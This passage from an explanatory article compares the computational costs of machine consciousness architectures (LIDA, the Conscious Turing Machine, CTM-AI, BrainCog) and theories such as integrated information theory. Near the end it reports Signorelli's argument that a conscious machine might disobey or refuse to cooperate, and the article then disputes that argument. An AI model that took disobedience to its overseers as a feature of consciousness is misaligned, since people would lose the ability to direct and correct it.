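The original LIDA stores much of its knowledge as graphs, in which nodes represent objects, actions and feelings, and links represent their relationships. Javier Snaider and Franklin later designed Vector LIDA, which represents this knowledge as vectors, or long lists of numbers. Franklin said the group was moving to vectors "for mostly computational reasons". According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (2021), the change resolved some of the graphs' problems with representation, flexibility and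 scalability.

Comparing graphs can take a lot of computation because the program has to work out which nodes correspond. The nodes of two ten-node graphs can be matched in 3,628,800 ways if they have no labels. Labels such as "plate" rule out most of these, so LIDA's graphs are usually much easier to compare than the worst case. Comparing two vectors of 1,000 numbers takes about 1,000 subtractions, however complex the situations they represent.

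Vector LIDA uses a code called modular composite representation. Each number in a vector is an integer from a small range, such as 0 to 15, and arithmetic wraps around at the end of the range, as on a clock. To record that the plate is the object of an action, the program adds the vector for "plate" to the vector for "object":

(3, 14, 7) + (5, 6, 12) = (8, 4, 3)

The second number is 4 because 14 + 6 = 20, which is 4 more than 16. Subtracting (5, 6, 12) recovers the plate. As in Spaun, the program can merge several such pairs into one vector of the same length. In *Integer Sparse Distributed Memory and Modular Composite Representation*, Snaider (2012) reports that a hierarchy of parts can be reconstructed from one vector.

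Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers this way takes 1,000 additions. The circular convolution in Spaun takes a million multiplications for vectors of that length if the program computes it directly, although faster methods exist. An integer from 0 to 15 needs only four bits, so each vector takes up 500 bytes instead of the 4,000 needed for 32-bit numbers.

But merged vectors are noisy, so the program has to look up the closest stored item to clean them up. Vector LIDA does this with an extension of sparse distributed memory, which spreads each item over many storage locations and finds it again by comparing a vector with the addresses of all the locations. With 100,000 locations and 1,000 numbers per address, one lookup takes about 100 million operations. That would take up all the processing time in one cycle on the processor in the LIDA example.

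The comparisons are independent, so a graphics chip can do many of them at once, and Snaider wrote a version of his memory systems for such chips. Vector LIDA replaces an irregular search through graphs with simple arithmetic that suits parallel hardware. It may well need more operations and still run faster. The size of any improvement is unknown without a timing comparison of the two versions of LIDA on the same task.

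### The Conscious Turing Machine

The Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, has many more parallel parts. In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum (2024) give it 2^24 (16,777,216) processors, each running its own programs. They chose this number because the human cortex has around ten million columns, which are small groups of neurons, and they wanted some processors left over for other functions.

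At every tick of the machine's clock, each processor enters a chunk into a competition. A chunk contains the processor's address, the time, a short message and a value for the message's importance. Chunks compete in pairs, and the winners compete with each other at the next tick. After 24 rounds, one chunk is left. It enters short-term memory, which holds only one chunk, and every processor receives it at the next tick.

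Each match is decided at random, with each side's chance of winning in proportion to its points. The winner takes over the loser's points and carries the total into the next match. Suppose four chunks have values of 1, 3, 4 and 8. In the first pair, the 3 wins with probability 3/4 and moves on with 4 points. In the second pair, the 8 wins with probability 2/3 and moves on with 12 points. The second pair's winner then wins the final with probability 12/16. The 8 therefore wins overall with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, which is its share of the 16 points. A processor's position in the tree makes no difference to its chances.

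The first level has 8,388,608 matches, the second has half as many, and so on down to one. The total is 16,777,215, because each match eliminates one chunk. A new competition starts at every tick, so 24 are under way at once and every level of the tree runs all its matches at every tick. At ten ticks per second, that makes 168 million matches per second. If each match takes ten operations, the tree performs 1.7 billion operations per second, a tiny fraction of the 10^19 that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated for simulating a human brain.

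The tree adds a delay. With ticks of 0.1 seconds, a competition takes 2.4 seconds, which is slow compared with human attention. Blum and Blum point out that groups of eight instead of two would reduce the number of levels to eight and the delay to 0.8 seconds. The total work would stay the same, since eliminating seven chunks in each of 2,396,745 groups takes 16,777,215 comparisons, but each group would have to make seven comparisons per tick instead of one.

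### The work outside the competition

The matches account for very little of the machine's computation. Blum and Blum assume that a processor's own clock runs 100 times as fast as the machine's clock, which allows each processor about 100 steps per tick. A message can also contain up to eight words that refer to earlier broadcasts, and a processor must look them up if the winning chunk's value exceeds the processor's threshold. The table shows the total computation, along with a case in which every processor is a language model with 8 billion parameters that generates 100 tokens per tick.

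| Part of one tick | Amount of work |
|---|---|
| Competition | 16.8 million matches |
| Broadcast | 16.8 million deliveries |
| Looking up eight words in every processor | 134 million lookups |
| 100 steps by every processor | 1.7 billion steps |
| 100 tokens from a language model in every processor | about 2.7 × 10^19 operations |

The last row assumes two operations per parameter for each token. The supercomputer El Capitan would need about 16 seconds to compute that tick. With simple processors, the whole machine could run on modest hardware, so the amount of computation it needs depends almost entirely on what designers put into the processors.

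Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. Every processor stores every chunk it submits or receives. With eight words per message, a chunk needs roughly 80 bytes. At eight ticks per second, the machine would accumulate about 77 terabytes in its first hour. Blum and Blum give it a lifetime of 2^34 ticks, or 68 years, and by then it would have stored 46 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a simulated human brain would need 1 to 3 petabytes, at least 15,000 times less.

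A programmer could reduce this computation considerably. All the processors hold identical copies of the broadcasts, so they could share one copy, and the program could look up each word once instead of 16.8 million times. A single weighted random draw could also replace the tree. None of these changes would alter the machine's behaviour. However, Blum and Blum argue that a simulation that modifies the machine's key internal structures will not, in general, have the experiences they attribute to the machine. On their view, these changes could therefore remove the experiences they most want to explain.

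Blum and Blum cut some features themselves, such as direct links between all processors. These would number 2^48, which they consider infeasible for a brain, and a processor with that many inputs might need its own competition tree. Their machine therefore starts with no links and adds one per tick, between the processors responsible for two successive broadcasts. This produces 2^34 links in a lifetime, or one for every 16,384 that full connection would need, though a second rule can add more.

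Links also reduce the delay. A message that goes through short-term memory takes 25 ticks to arrive, but a linked processor can receive it directly. When the machine learns to ride a bicycle, its processors at first communicate by broadcast and later mostly through links. The processors don't store what they receive through links, because there could be too much to store in one tick. As a result, the machine can't always fully explain its own actions.

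*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) describes the Conscious Turing Machine as a framework for understanding consciousness, "not a blueprint for designing a conscious AI". Blum and Blum emphasise that it is not a model of the brain either. It has no neurons, and its short-term memory holds one chunk for simplicity, not because of evidence that people can hold only one.

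### Language agents with a workspace

A language agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act, usually with a separate memory. Designers can arrange several of these agents around a workspace, each specializing in a different kind of information or tool.

A cycle with k specialists takes k model calls to collect their answers. Picking the winner with a simple formula takes no further calls. Broadcasting takes none either, because the program adds the winning text to each specialist's next prompt, but this makes the prompts longer. If each answer has 200 tokens, a broadcast to six specialists adds 1,200 input tokens per cycle, compared with 6,000 if every specialist reads every other's answer. With 32 specialists, the numbers are 6,400 and 198,400. If the prompts keep all earlier broadcasts, each specialist reads 1,800 extra tokens in the tenth cycle.

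Some versions of global workspace theory, such as the one in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), require the workspace to integrate and manipulate its content, whereas the Conscious Turing Machine's short-term memory only stores and sends it. An agent could meet this requirement with one more model call to combine the selected information before the broadcast, for a total of k + 1 calls per cycle. The extra call can't start until the specialists have finished, so it might double the delay even if it adds little to the total work.

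Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that existing language agents nearly satisfy global workspace theory and would need only simple changes to satisfy it fully. If so, the workspace would add little to the computation that the language models already require.

### CTM-AI and its measured costs

In *CTM-AI* (2026), Yu, Zhao and colleagues, including Lenore and Manuel Blum, built a working version of the Conscious Turing Machine from language models. For example, to decide whether a character in a television clip is being sarcastic, CTM-AI uses three processors. One processes the silent video, one the sound and one the transcript. Each returns a short finding, questions for the others, and a score for how relevant, confident and surprising the finding is.

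The program then picks one finding by a weighted random draw. This draw replaces the tree because the tasks typically involved fewer than ten processors. If the finding's score is high enough, the program bases its answer on it. Otherwise the program broadcasts the finding, links the processor that produced it to others that seem to have useful information, lets linked processors answer each other's questions, and starts another round.

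With K processors and L links, a full round takes 2(K + L) calls: K for the findings, K for deciding on links, and 2L for the exchanges. Three processors with one link need eight calls per round. Calls of the same kind run in parallel, so Yu and colleagues estimate that a round takes three times as long as a single call, regardless of the number of processors.

They tested this estimate indirectly by varying the number of processors on tasks that require several software tools. The last column is the average over three groups of tasks.

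| Processors | Model calls | Seconds | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 67 | 41.8% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 111 | 45.8% |
| 4 | 18.1 | 141 | 54.9% |
| 8 | 31.7 | 168 | 56.2% |
| 16 | 58.2 | 285 | 61.3% |
| 32 | 108.0 | 427 | 62.3% |

Going from 1 to 32 processors increased the number of calls 19-fold but the time only about sixfold, so running calls in parallel helped, but less than the estimate implies. Dividing the calls by 2(K + L) gives about 2.8 rounds with one processor and 1.6 with 32. The larger system apparently needed fewer rounds, but each took roughly 270 seconds instead of 24. Longer prompts, limits on simultaneous requests and waiting for the slowest of 32 calls could all have lengthened each round.

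The last 16 processors added 50 calls and 142 seconds per task, but the system solved only one more task in a hundred.

Yu and colleagues also compared CTM-AI with the same language model without a workspace. The scores are accuracy for the first two tasks and success rates for the others.

| Task | Single model: score, calls, seconds | CTM-AI: score, calls, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting sarcasm | 71.7, 1.0, 7.2 | 72.2, 9.7, 18.7 |
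| Detecting humour | 70.8, 1.0, 8.8 | 72.1, 17.0, 42.8 |
| Using several tools | 32.9, 5.2, 85 | 62.9, 12.5, 186 |
| Using websites | 12.1, 7.7, 122 | 25.1, 38.2, 106 |

The extra calls were hardly worth making for sarcasm, where they added about one correct answer in 356 clips. With a different language model, CTM-AI was less accurate than the single model at detecting humour (66.6 percent compared with 70.2 percent).

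On the tool tasks, CTM-AI made 2.4 times as many calls as the single model and nearly doubled its success rate. Mixture-of-Agents, in which several agents revise their answers in layers, solved 58.3 percent of these tasks but needed 19.4 calls and 356 seconds per task. On websites, CTM-AI made five times as many calls as the single model but finished sooner because it needed 5.2 actions per task instead of 7.7. Actions on a website must happen one after another, so using more parallel computation for each action can save time overall.

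Much of the benefit comes from the serial part of the design, in which each round has to wait for the one before. Allowing up to four rounds instead of one raised the sarcasm score from 65.0 to 73.8. Preventing further rounds lowered the score by 6.7 points, removing the competition lowered it by 5.6, removing the links by 3.9 and removing the broadcast by 3.5. The links account for at least half the calls in a full round, so a designer with limited computing resources might reasonably remove them first.

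*CTM-AI* states in its main text that forming links needs no extra calls, but an appendix counts K calls for it. The appendix seems more reliable, since a test with 512 processors used about 1,022 calls for one query, almost exactly 2K. That query used 931,000 tokens, or about 911 per call. Yu and colleagues present the test as evidence that such a system can run, not that it is efficient.

At the same rate, one round with 2^24 processors would take 34 million calls and 31 billion tokens, or about $3,000 if a million tokens cost ten cents. The theoretical machine completes ten competitions per second, whereas a single call took 7.2 seconds in the sarcasm test. Language models make the processors far more capable than 100 steps per tick would allow, but they make it unrealistic to have nearly as many processors as the theory proposes.

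### Fewer features and special circuits

Other designers save computation by narrowing what the system has to represent. The synthetic consciousness architecture, a theoretical proposal, leaves out features to stay feasible. The attention model of NiHA, a humanoid robot architecture, considers only five physical features. The saving depends on how the program uses the features. If each has ten possible values, ten features have 10 billion combinations and five have 100,000. Cutting from ten features to five would therefore greatly reduce the storage needed by a program that keeps an entry for every combination, but would only halve the work of one that scores each feature separately.

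Frank van der Velde's neural blackboard reduces the number of connections. Each concept stays in one place as a group of neurons, and a shared network temporarily connects concepts, for example to represent that the cup is on the table. Connecting each of 10,000 concepts directly to every other would take almost 100 million connections. With 100 temporary slots, the network needs only a million connections from concepts to slots and about 10,000 between the slots. In exchange, the blackboard has a limited capacity, like a global workspace, and only 100 concepts can take part at once.

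The blackboard architecture is more biologically detailed than LIDA because its parts are networks of neurons. Van der Velde has used it to describe consciousness as a process of queries and answers. Each answer can lead to the next query, which makes the process serial, but the neurons that produce an answer work in parallel.

Pentti Haikonen, a Finnish engineer, designed an architecture of artificial neurons that learn to associate signals with each other without running a program. He built a small robot, XCR-1, that uses dedicated associative circuits instead of a microprocessor. If a memory holds 1,000 patterns of 100 signals each, a serial program needs up to 100,000 comparisons to find the best match. Circuits can make the same comparisons all at once, which saves time but requires 100,000 small circuits.

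Haikonen's approach deals with the mismatch between parallel designs and serial computers, but the result is hard to change. A programmer can double the number of patterns by allocating more memory, whereas an engineer has to build more circuits. The modules in his architecture also signal each other directly rather than through a central workspace, so the wiring could grow with the square of the number of modules unless the designer restricts it.

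BrainCog, a software engine from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, keeps the most biological detail of these designs. It provides spiking neurons, learning rules and models of brain areas for building systems with perception, decision-making and aspects of self-awareness, such as recognising one's own body. The amount of computation depends largely on the neuron model. By Izhikevich's counts, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs 300 times as many operations as an integrate-and-fire one. Researchers can therefore reduce the computation by choosing simpler neurons, but the engine's purpose still requires them to simulate neurons.

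### The designs compared

CTM-AI is the only one of these designs with detailed measurements of calls and delays, and it is among the least brain-like. The numbers for the Conscious Turing Machine come from its mathematical definition. For most of the others, no figures seem to be available for how much computation a complete agent needs, so the table can't show whether making a machine consciousness architecture more brain-like increases the computation it requires.

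| Design | Biological fidelity | Parallel part | Serial part | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA | Low: nodes stand for patterns of neural activity | Codelets, memories, overlapping cycles | One broadcast at a time | None known |
| Vector LIDA | Low: distributed codes, no neurons | As in LIDA, plus memory lookups | One broadcast at a time | None known |
| Conscious Turing Machine | Very low, by intention | 2^24 processors and the matches at each level | 24 levels, one winning chunk | 2.4 seconds per competition, in theory |
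| CTM-AI | Very low: language models | Calls to all processors | One winner per round, successive rounds | 5.6 to 108 calls and 67 to 427 seconds per tool task |
| Neural blackboard | Medium: groups of neurons | Concepts and temporary connections | Successive queries | None known |
| Haikonen's architecture | Medium: simple associative neurons | All circuits | No central selection | None known |
| BrainCog | Medium to high: spiking neurons | Neurons and brain areas | Depends on the system built | None known for a complete conscious agent |

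## Arguments over whether consciousness requires costly biological detail

A designer can leave out neurons, store one shared copy of a broadcast or run a parallel design on a serial processor, and the machine can still do its tasks. Almost all these shortcuts are compatible with consciousness if the right organisation is enough to produce it, but some would rule it out if consciousness depends on physical wiring or living chemistry.

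*From cacophony to hierarchy* sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description they treat as critical. The first two columns below summarise its five levels, and the third, inferred from them, lists what a designer could omit if each level were the critical one.

| Critical level | What has to match | What a designer could omit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Responses to inputs | Any internal mechanism |
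| Computation | Internal functions, such as a workspace | Neurons, chemistry, the type of hardware |
| Intrinsic causal structure | How the physical parts affect each other | Chemistry, but not the physical connections |
| Organism | A body that regulates and maintains itself | Perhaps the biological materials |
| Organism and environment | The body's interaction with its surroundings as well | Perhaps the biological materials |

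Some theories also hold that consciousness requires particular materials, which the framework treats as an extra constraint that can apply at several levels. When its designers assessed current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and how much weight they gave each level. They warn that this range shows how much the result depends on assumptions and isn't an estimate. Any figure for the computation a conscious machine needs will depend at least as much on the choice of level.

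### Functionalism and the replacement of neurons

Computational functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes an influential argument for this view by Zenon Pylyshyn. In his thought experiment, surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with microchips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person would behave the same way and still report seeing colours and feeling pain, even if their consciousness faded during the operation.

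This is a good argument for dropping biological materials, but it doesn't justify dropping much computation, because the chips have to reproduce every effect a neuron has on other neurons. LIDA and the Conscious Turing Machine have no neurons, so their designers need the stronger claim that consciousness depends on a much coarser organisation.

The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that anyone could replace even one neuron with a chip. According to Campero and colleagues, she argues that a substitute would have to respond to many chemicals at different places on its surface, in ways that depend on its history. It would also have to keep changing its connections and its release of transmitters. A chip that did all this might need nearly as much internal detail as the cell.

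A functionalist can reply that only some of these effects matter for consciousness. For example, neurons give off heat, but few people would insist that a chip must give off the same amount to be conscious. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, accept that a model may not need every low-level detail to reproduce a higher-level property. They rule out replicating human consciousness with present technology, but they don't rule out a different, artificial kind of consciousness. They recommend using the brain's known mechanisms as a benchmark, without claiming that every conscious system must have them.

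### Playing back a recording

If neural activity alone were enough for consciousness, a machine could avoid nearly all its computation by playing back a recording of that activity. To examine this possibility, Gidon and colleagues built a small simulation with two input nodes and five Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. A green light activates both inputs and makes all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light makes only one fire.

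They recorded the voltage of every neuron during the green light and then forced the neurons to repeat those voltages. At one sample every 0.1 milliseconds, one second of the recording contains 50,000 numbers. By Izhikevich's count, calculating the same voltages would take about 6 million operations.

Functionalists can reject the recording because a computation includes what the system would have done with other inputs. A playback produces the green pattern even if the light is red. But Gidon and colleagues also tested a subtler kind of playback, using a simulated voltage clamp that measures each neuron's voltage and injects current only if the voltage departs from the recording.

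When the light is red, the clamp forces the neurons into the pattern recorded under green light. When the light is green, the neurons produce that pattern on their own and the clamp injects nothing. But while the clamp is on, the neurons cannot respond in any other way, so the system no longer performs the original computation. A functionalist therefore has to accept that a device can alter or even abolish consciousness without changing any neuron's activity. Gidon and colleagues take this as evidence against functionalism.

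The result is strange but not contradictory. The clamp is a physical device connected to the neurons, and a functionalist can count it as part of the system even when it injects no current. Many ordinary properties also depend on what would happen in other circumstances, such as the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops.

A functionalist who answers this way has to be careful about some ways of reducing computation. A program could store its responses to common situations and look them up instead of computing them. It would behave identically in those situations, but it might no longer have the organisation that supposedly produces consciousness.

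### Parallelism and timing

Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers. They group the objections by whether they concern inputs and outputs, algorithms, or physical implementation, and rate the force of each from degree 1 to degree 3. Degree 1 objections challenge functionalism without ruling out digital consciousness, degree 2 objections raise serious practical difficulties, and degree 3 objections imply that digital consciousness is impossible.

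Campero and colleagues classify parallelism as an objection about algorithms, with a force of degree 1. A machine's architecture limits the time and space a computation takes, but the usual definition of an algorithm leaves out the architecture. If parallelism matters, functionalists could add it to their definition of the right organisation and keep the rest of their theory. Campero and colleagues also note that the hardware for current AI models is truly parallel, as the brain is, so requiring parallelism would not rule out that hardware. They also discuss control flow (the order in which a machine executes instructions) here, and argue that constraints on it would threaten digital consciousness only if they were especially hard to satisfy.

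Their reasoning seems right if the requirement is mild, such as having several processes active at once. It would be less reassuring if every neuron needed its own processor, because even the largest computers simulate many neurons on each chip.

Consciousness may also depend on how fast a computation runs. Campero and colleagues cite Derek Shiller's question of what happens if someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and resumes it 1,000 years later. On a smaller scale, the human-scale simulation of 2022 took at least 65 seconds to simulate each second of brain time. This delay matters only if consciousness depends on the real duration of events and not just their order. In that case, the simulation would have to run at least 65 times faster to be conscious.

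A more threatening objection, of degree 2, is that consciousness may be computable but intractable. The usual neuron models give little support for this. For a fixed level of detail and number of connections per neuron, the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a human brain, about 10^19 operations per second, is huge but doesn't reflect exponential growth. The objection holds only if consciousness depends on some further process that is far harder to simulate. Quantum effects in neurons might be such a process, but any role for them in consciousness is highly speculative.

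### Biological computationalism

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru defend biological computationalism, a position between functionalism and biological naturalism. Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on the distinctive properties of living systems, and its best-known recent defence is Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Milinkovic and Aru agree with functionalists that the brain computes, but think it computes very differently from a digital computer.

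*Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, published by Neuroscience News, includes a statement listing three properties of biological computation. One is that it combines discrete and continuous processes. Spikes are discrete events, but they arise from continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations, which the spikes change in turn. Milinkovic gives the example of neurons that never spike and instead pass on a graded voltage, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes. Electric fields from groups of neurons also affect how easily nearby neurons fire.

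Biological computation also has no clear boundary between software and hardware. A program can run on many processors because their instruction sets separate it from the circuits. In a neuron, however, changing the ion channels changes the computation.

A shortage of energy shapes how the brain computes. Some neurons that don't need to fire at high rates save energy on each spike by adjusting their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels. Milinkovic and Aru suggest that the close coupling between molecules, cells and whole-brain activity developed because keeping these levels separate would take too much energy.

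According to Milinkovic, a conscious machine would have to reproduce:

- hybrid computation, in which discrete events and continuous processes influence each other
- scale integration, in which small-scale and large-scale activity depend on each other
- co-determination of dynamics and structure, in which activity changes the physical medium and the medium changes the activity

Milinkovic describes these three conditions as necessary at best, so a machine that met them all might still not be conscious. The machine would not have to be made of living cells. He mentions neuromorphic, fluid-based and field-based hardware as possibilities, though nobody yet knows how to build a suitable machine.

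Milinkovic and Aru would regard even a digital simulation with 10,000 compartments per neuron as an approximation of the brain's continuous processes, so on their view more computation wouldn't make it conscious. But a physical system that has those processes, like the analogue neurons of BrainScaleS, doesn't need to calculate them. Biological detail might therefore be very expensive to simulate but cheap to run in the right material, with most of the money going into designing and manufacturing the hardware.

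### Evidence and replies

Milinkovic supports scale integration with measurements of how closely large-scale brain activity depends on small-scale activity. He and his colleagues found more integration in people who were awake than in people who were in deep sleep or anaesthetised with propofol or xenon. Ketamine sometimes preserved or increased integration.

They also found less integration in REM sleep than in waking, although people often have vivid dreams in REM sleep. The measure may therefore track wakefulness more than experience. Even a perfect correlation in human brains couldn't show that a machine needs the same property to be conscious.

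*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) makes a more general objection. Milinkovic and Aru connect their properties with features of experience such as its unity and its sensitivity to context, but they don't fully establish that the properties are part of what consciousness is, and not just part of how evolution happened to produce it. This seems to be the weakest point in their case, because the properties could be like feathers, which are important to how birds fly but which aeroplanes don't need.

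*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) replies to the argument from continuous processes. Digital computers store numbers with limited precision, so they can't follow a chaotic continuous system exactly, but they can reproduce its long-run statistics. One example is to start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Two typical starting values that differ by one millionth give unrelated sequences after about 20 steps, because the difference roughly doubles at each step. Both sequences still spend about half their steps above 0.5.

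Two people's brains also never follow exactly the same trajectory, nor does one brain on two different days, so consciousness can hardly require an exact match. However, this reply doesn't address the claim that the continuous process must physically occur. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that simulated metabolism differs physically from real metabolism, but points out that this difference alone doesn't show that consciousness needs the real kind.

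*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues that consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic organisation, including the timing of its parts and how they respond to interventions. On this view, biological tissue may be unnecessary, and researchers should judge neuromorphic and analogue hardware on its own merits. A designer could then omit the chemistry but might have to keep some physical features that ordinary programs leave out.

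*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) ties consciousness to a living system's investment in its own continued existence. On this view, a machine with the right causal organisation still wouldn't be conscious without real metabolism. If that is true, neither the architectures nor the brain simulations in earlier sections could be conscious, however much computation they used.

### A neuromorphic twin

In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024) argue that neuromorphic engineering removes most in-principle objections to artificial consciousness. They accept that standard computers, which separate processor and memory, are arguably inadequate. But neuromorphic chips avoid that separation, and future ones made of flexible carbon-based materials could imitate neurons more closely still.

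Benitez and colleagues revise the neuron-replacement argument so that it no longer needs perfect copies of neurons. In their version, a baby's cortex is degenerating, and doctors implant a neuromorphic chip that helps with movement and speech. The chip receives signals from the child's senses and muscles, and it learns as the child grows. Engineers later combine what many such chips have learned into a complete artificial brain and put it in a robot. If every part of this brain can contribute to conscious experience in a patient, Benitez and colleagues see no reason why the whole couldn't be conscious.

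The growing chip makes the scenario more realistic, but the last step, combining chips from many patients, is doubtful. In each patient, the chip works with a living brain, and it might help produce conscious experience only because the living part supplies something the chip lacks. The combined chips would still lack it.

Benitez and colleagues also propose a design, the Conductor Model of Consciousness, with four networks:

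- an encoder, which interprets sensory activity
- a generator, which produces imagined sensory activity
- a discriminator, which judges whether the activity came from outside or inside
- a conductor, which controls the flow of information and teaches the discriminator which activity is real

For example, a kitchen robot might imagine a clean plate while planning to wash a dirty one. The conductor marks the image as internally generated, so the robot doesn't put the dirty plate away. The conductor also controls learning. When the robot is awake, its encoder learns from real input. During a dream-like phase, the generator learns to produce more realistic images, and the discriminator learns to detect them.

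According to this model, a conscious agent needs representations of an outer and an inner world and the ability to act on both. It also needs a conductor that can tell which world it is acting on, and a sense of self associated with the conductor and influenced by emotions. None of these conditions explicitly involves ion channels or spikes, so it isn't clear how much biological detail they require. If the four networks were the same size, running all of them would take about four times as much computation as running the encoder alone. That increase is modest compared with the computation needed to simulate neurons in detail, but Benitez and colleagues give no operation count for the design.

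### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and others, ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts constrain each other's past and future states. Its measure, Φ, is high if the system as a whole has causal powers that its parts don't have separately. A system's activity and behaviour don't determine its Φ, and a network whose neurons are all silent can have a high Φ if they can affect each other.

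Farisco and colleagues report Tononi's view that a digital simulation of a brain can't be conscious, whereas a neuromorphic computer could be. In a simulation, a few processors update millions of model neurons in turn. The physical parts that affect each other are transistors, which are arranged the same way whatever program is running. A neuromorphic computer could have a physical unit for each neuron and physical connections between the units.

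This would rule out sharing a processor among many parts, which is one of the most useful savings. A parallel design would need parallel hardware even if a serial computer could run it fast enough. However, the theory may allow a designer to replace neurons with silicon, provided the causal structure is right.

David Chalmers has questioned why an ordinary computer can't have a high Φ. Such computers can run the kinds of automaton that have non-zero Φ, and the theory uses the level of description at which Φ is greatest. Campero and colleagues answer that, under the theory, Φ stays low at every level because the simulated parts affect each other only through components such as a serial processor.

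He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, prove that a network's behaviour can leave its integrated information (Φ) completely undetermined. They compare a network of four units connected in loops with a chain in which signals travel only forwards. Both give the same outputs for the same inputs after the same delay, so no number of input-output tests can distinguish them, but Φ is 0.28 bits in the looped network and zero in the chain. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network is being tested after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

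A critic can use the same result against the theory. The two networks would produce identical reports of experience, so no report could confirm that one is conscious and the other isn't. Internal recordings can show which network has loops, but not whether loops make a system conscious.

### The cost of calculating Φ

Calculating Φ takes an enormous amount of computation. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure its software uses for version 3.0 of the theory. The user supplies a table with the probability of every next state given every current state. For each group of units, the program works out how the group's current state constrains the past and future states of every other possible group. It cuts the connections within each such pair in every allowed way and keeps the cut that makes the least difference. Finally, it cuts the whole system in two in every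 possible way, repeats the analysis for each cut, and again looks for the one that makes the least difference.

The program has to try every cut because a system's integration is measured at its weakest division. A system of seven units has 127 possible groups of units and 126 possible one-directional cuts. The program therefore analyses 127 versions of the system, one uncut and 126 cut, each with 127 × 127 pairs of groups in two directions of time.

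| Units | Pairs of groups to analyse | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 686 | 1 second |
| 5 | 59,582 | 16 seconds |
| 7 | 4.1 million | 2.75 hours |
| 10 | 2.1 billion | not reported |

The number of pairs doesn't include the different ways of cutting each pair, or smaller systems within the main one, but the software can skip some of the work. The times, from the preprint *PyPhi* (2017), are for rings of simple logic gates on 32 processor cores. The preprint gives the growth in computing time as n × 53^n for n units, and the practical limit as about 10 to 12 units. If the time grew at that rate from seven units, ten units would take 67 years, so shortcuts presumably make the larger systems feasible when their structure is favourable.

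Version 4.0 of the theory still requires a search for the least damaging cut. According to *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026), the search for a system of n units grows as n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. That product is about 3.6 million for 10 units and 2.4 × 10^18 for 20.

All this computation is needed to measure a system's Φ, not to run the system, and a machine with a high Φ wouldn't have to calculate that value. A ring of seven gates needs only seven gate updates per step, but calculating its Φ took 32 cores almost three hours. For the 302 neurons of a worm, n × 53^n is about 10^523, although a Loihi 2 chip can simulate them faster than real time.

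If the theory is right, the measurement problem still matters to designers, because someone who removes connections to save computation may be unable to calculate how much Φ the machine has lost. Small changes can also have large effects. In one network that He and colleagues studied, an arbitrarily small change in the reliability of one unit reduced integrated information from 1.13 to 0.33 bits.

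### Signorelli's argument that consciousness makes machines worse

Signorelli (2017), in *Types of Cognition and its Implications for future High-Level Cognitive Machines*, argues that consciousness would make a machine slower and less accurate, even if a designer knew how to build a conscious one. He starts from a classification by Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith, who separate conscious contents (what someone is aware of) from conscious processing (deliberate control over how they think). Signorelli assigns a type of machine to each combination of the two.

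| Type of cognition | Contents | Processing | Example | Machine | Expected disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not conscious | Automatic | Controlling movement | Machine-Machine | Needs a lot of learning |
| 1 | Conscious | Automatic | Quick answers to trick questions | Conscious Machine | Less accurate |
| 2 | Conscious | Deliberate | Reasoning | Super Machine | Slower, clumsier and may not obey |
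| ∞ | Not conscious | Conscious | None established | Subjective Machine | May not understand people |

In people, type 0 processing takes about 40 milliseconds and type 1 about 200. People become conscious of what they perceive after roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds, a delay Signorelli attributes to the brain repeatedly processing the same information in loops. Deliberate reasoning takes even longer and interferes with automatic control of movement. Signorelli concludes that a conscious machine could be fast but inaccurate or accurate but slow, and that either kind might refuse to cooperate.

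Because the timings measure biological neurons, they are a weak basis for predicting a machine's speed, which depends on its processor and design. LIDA can choose a coalition with a few dozen comparisons, while one model call in CTM-AI took several seconds.

The need for repeated processing is more likely to carry over to machines, because a second pass can't start until the first has finished, however much parallel hardware is available. On tasks with several software tools, CTM-AI took more than twice as long as a single language model but was nearly twice as successful. CTM-AI may not be conscious, but its results show that a workspace can make a machine slower without making it less accurate.

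People also make mistakes for reasons that a designer could avoid. If reasoning interferes with movement because both use the same neural resources, a robot could have separate modules for them, though this would take more memory and training. A conscious machine could also use an ordinary calculator program for arithmetic, just as people use calculators.

Signorelli's claim that the machine would be disobedient depends partly on his view that no algorithm could produce or control consciousness. He bases this view on the work of Gödel and Turing, who proved that no algorithm can solve certain problems, but didn't prove that producing consciousness is one of them. He also argues that binary code can't capture the brain because neurons communicate by more than spikes. But a binary computer can represent graded voltages and chemical concentrations to any practical precision, as the Hodgkin-Huxley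 simulations in earlier sections routinely do.

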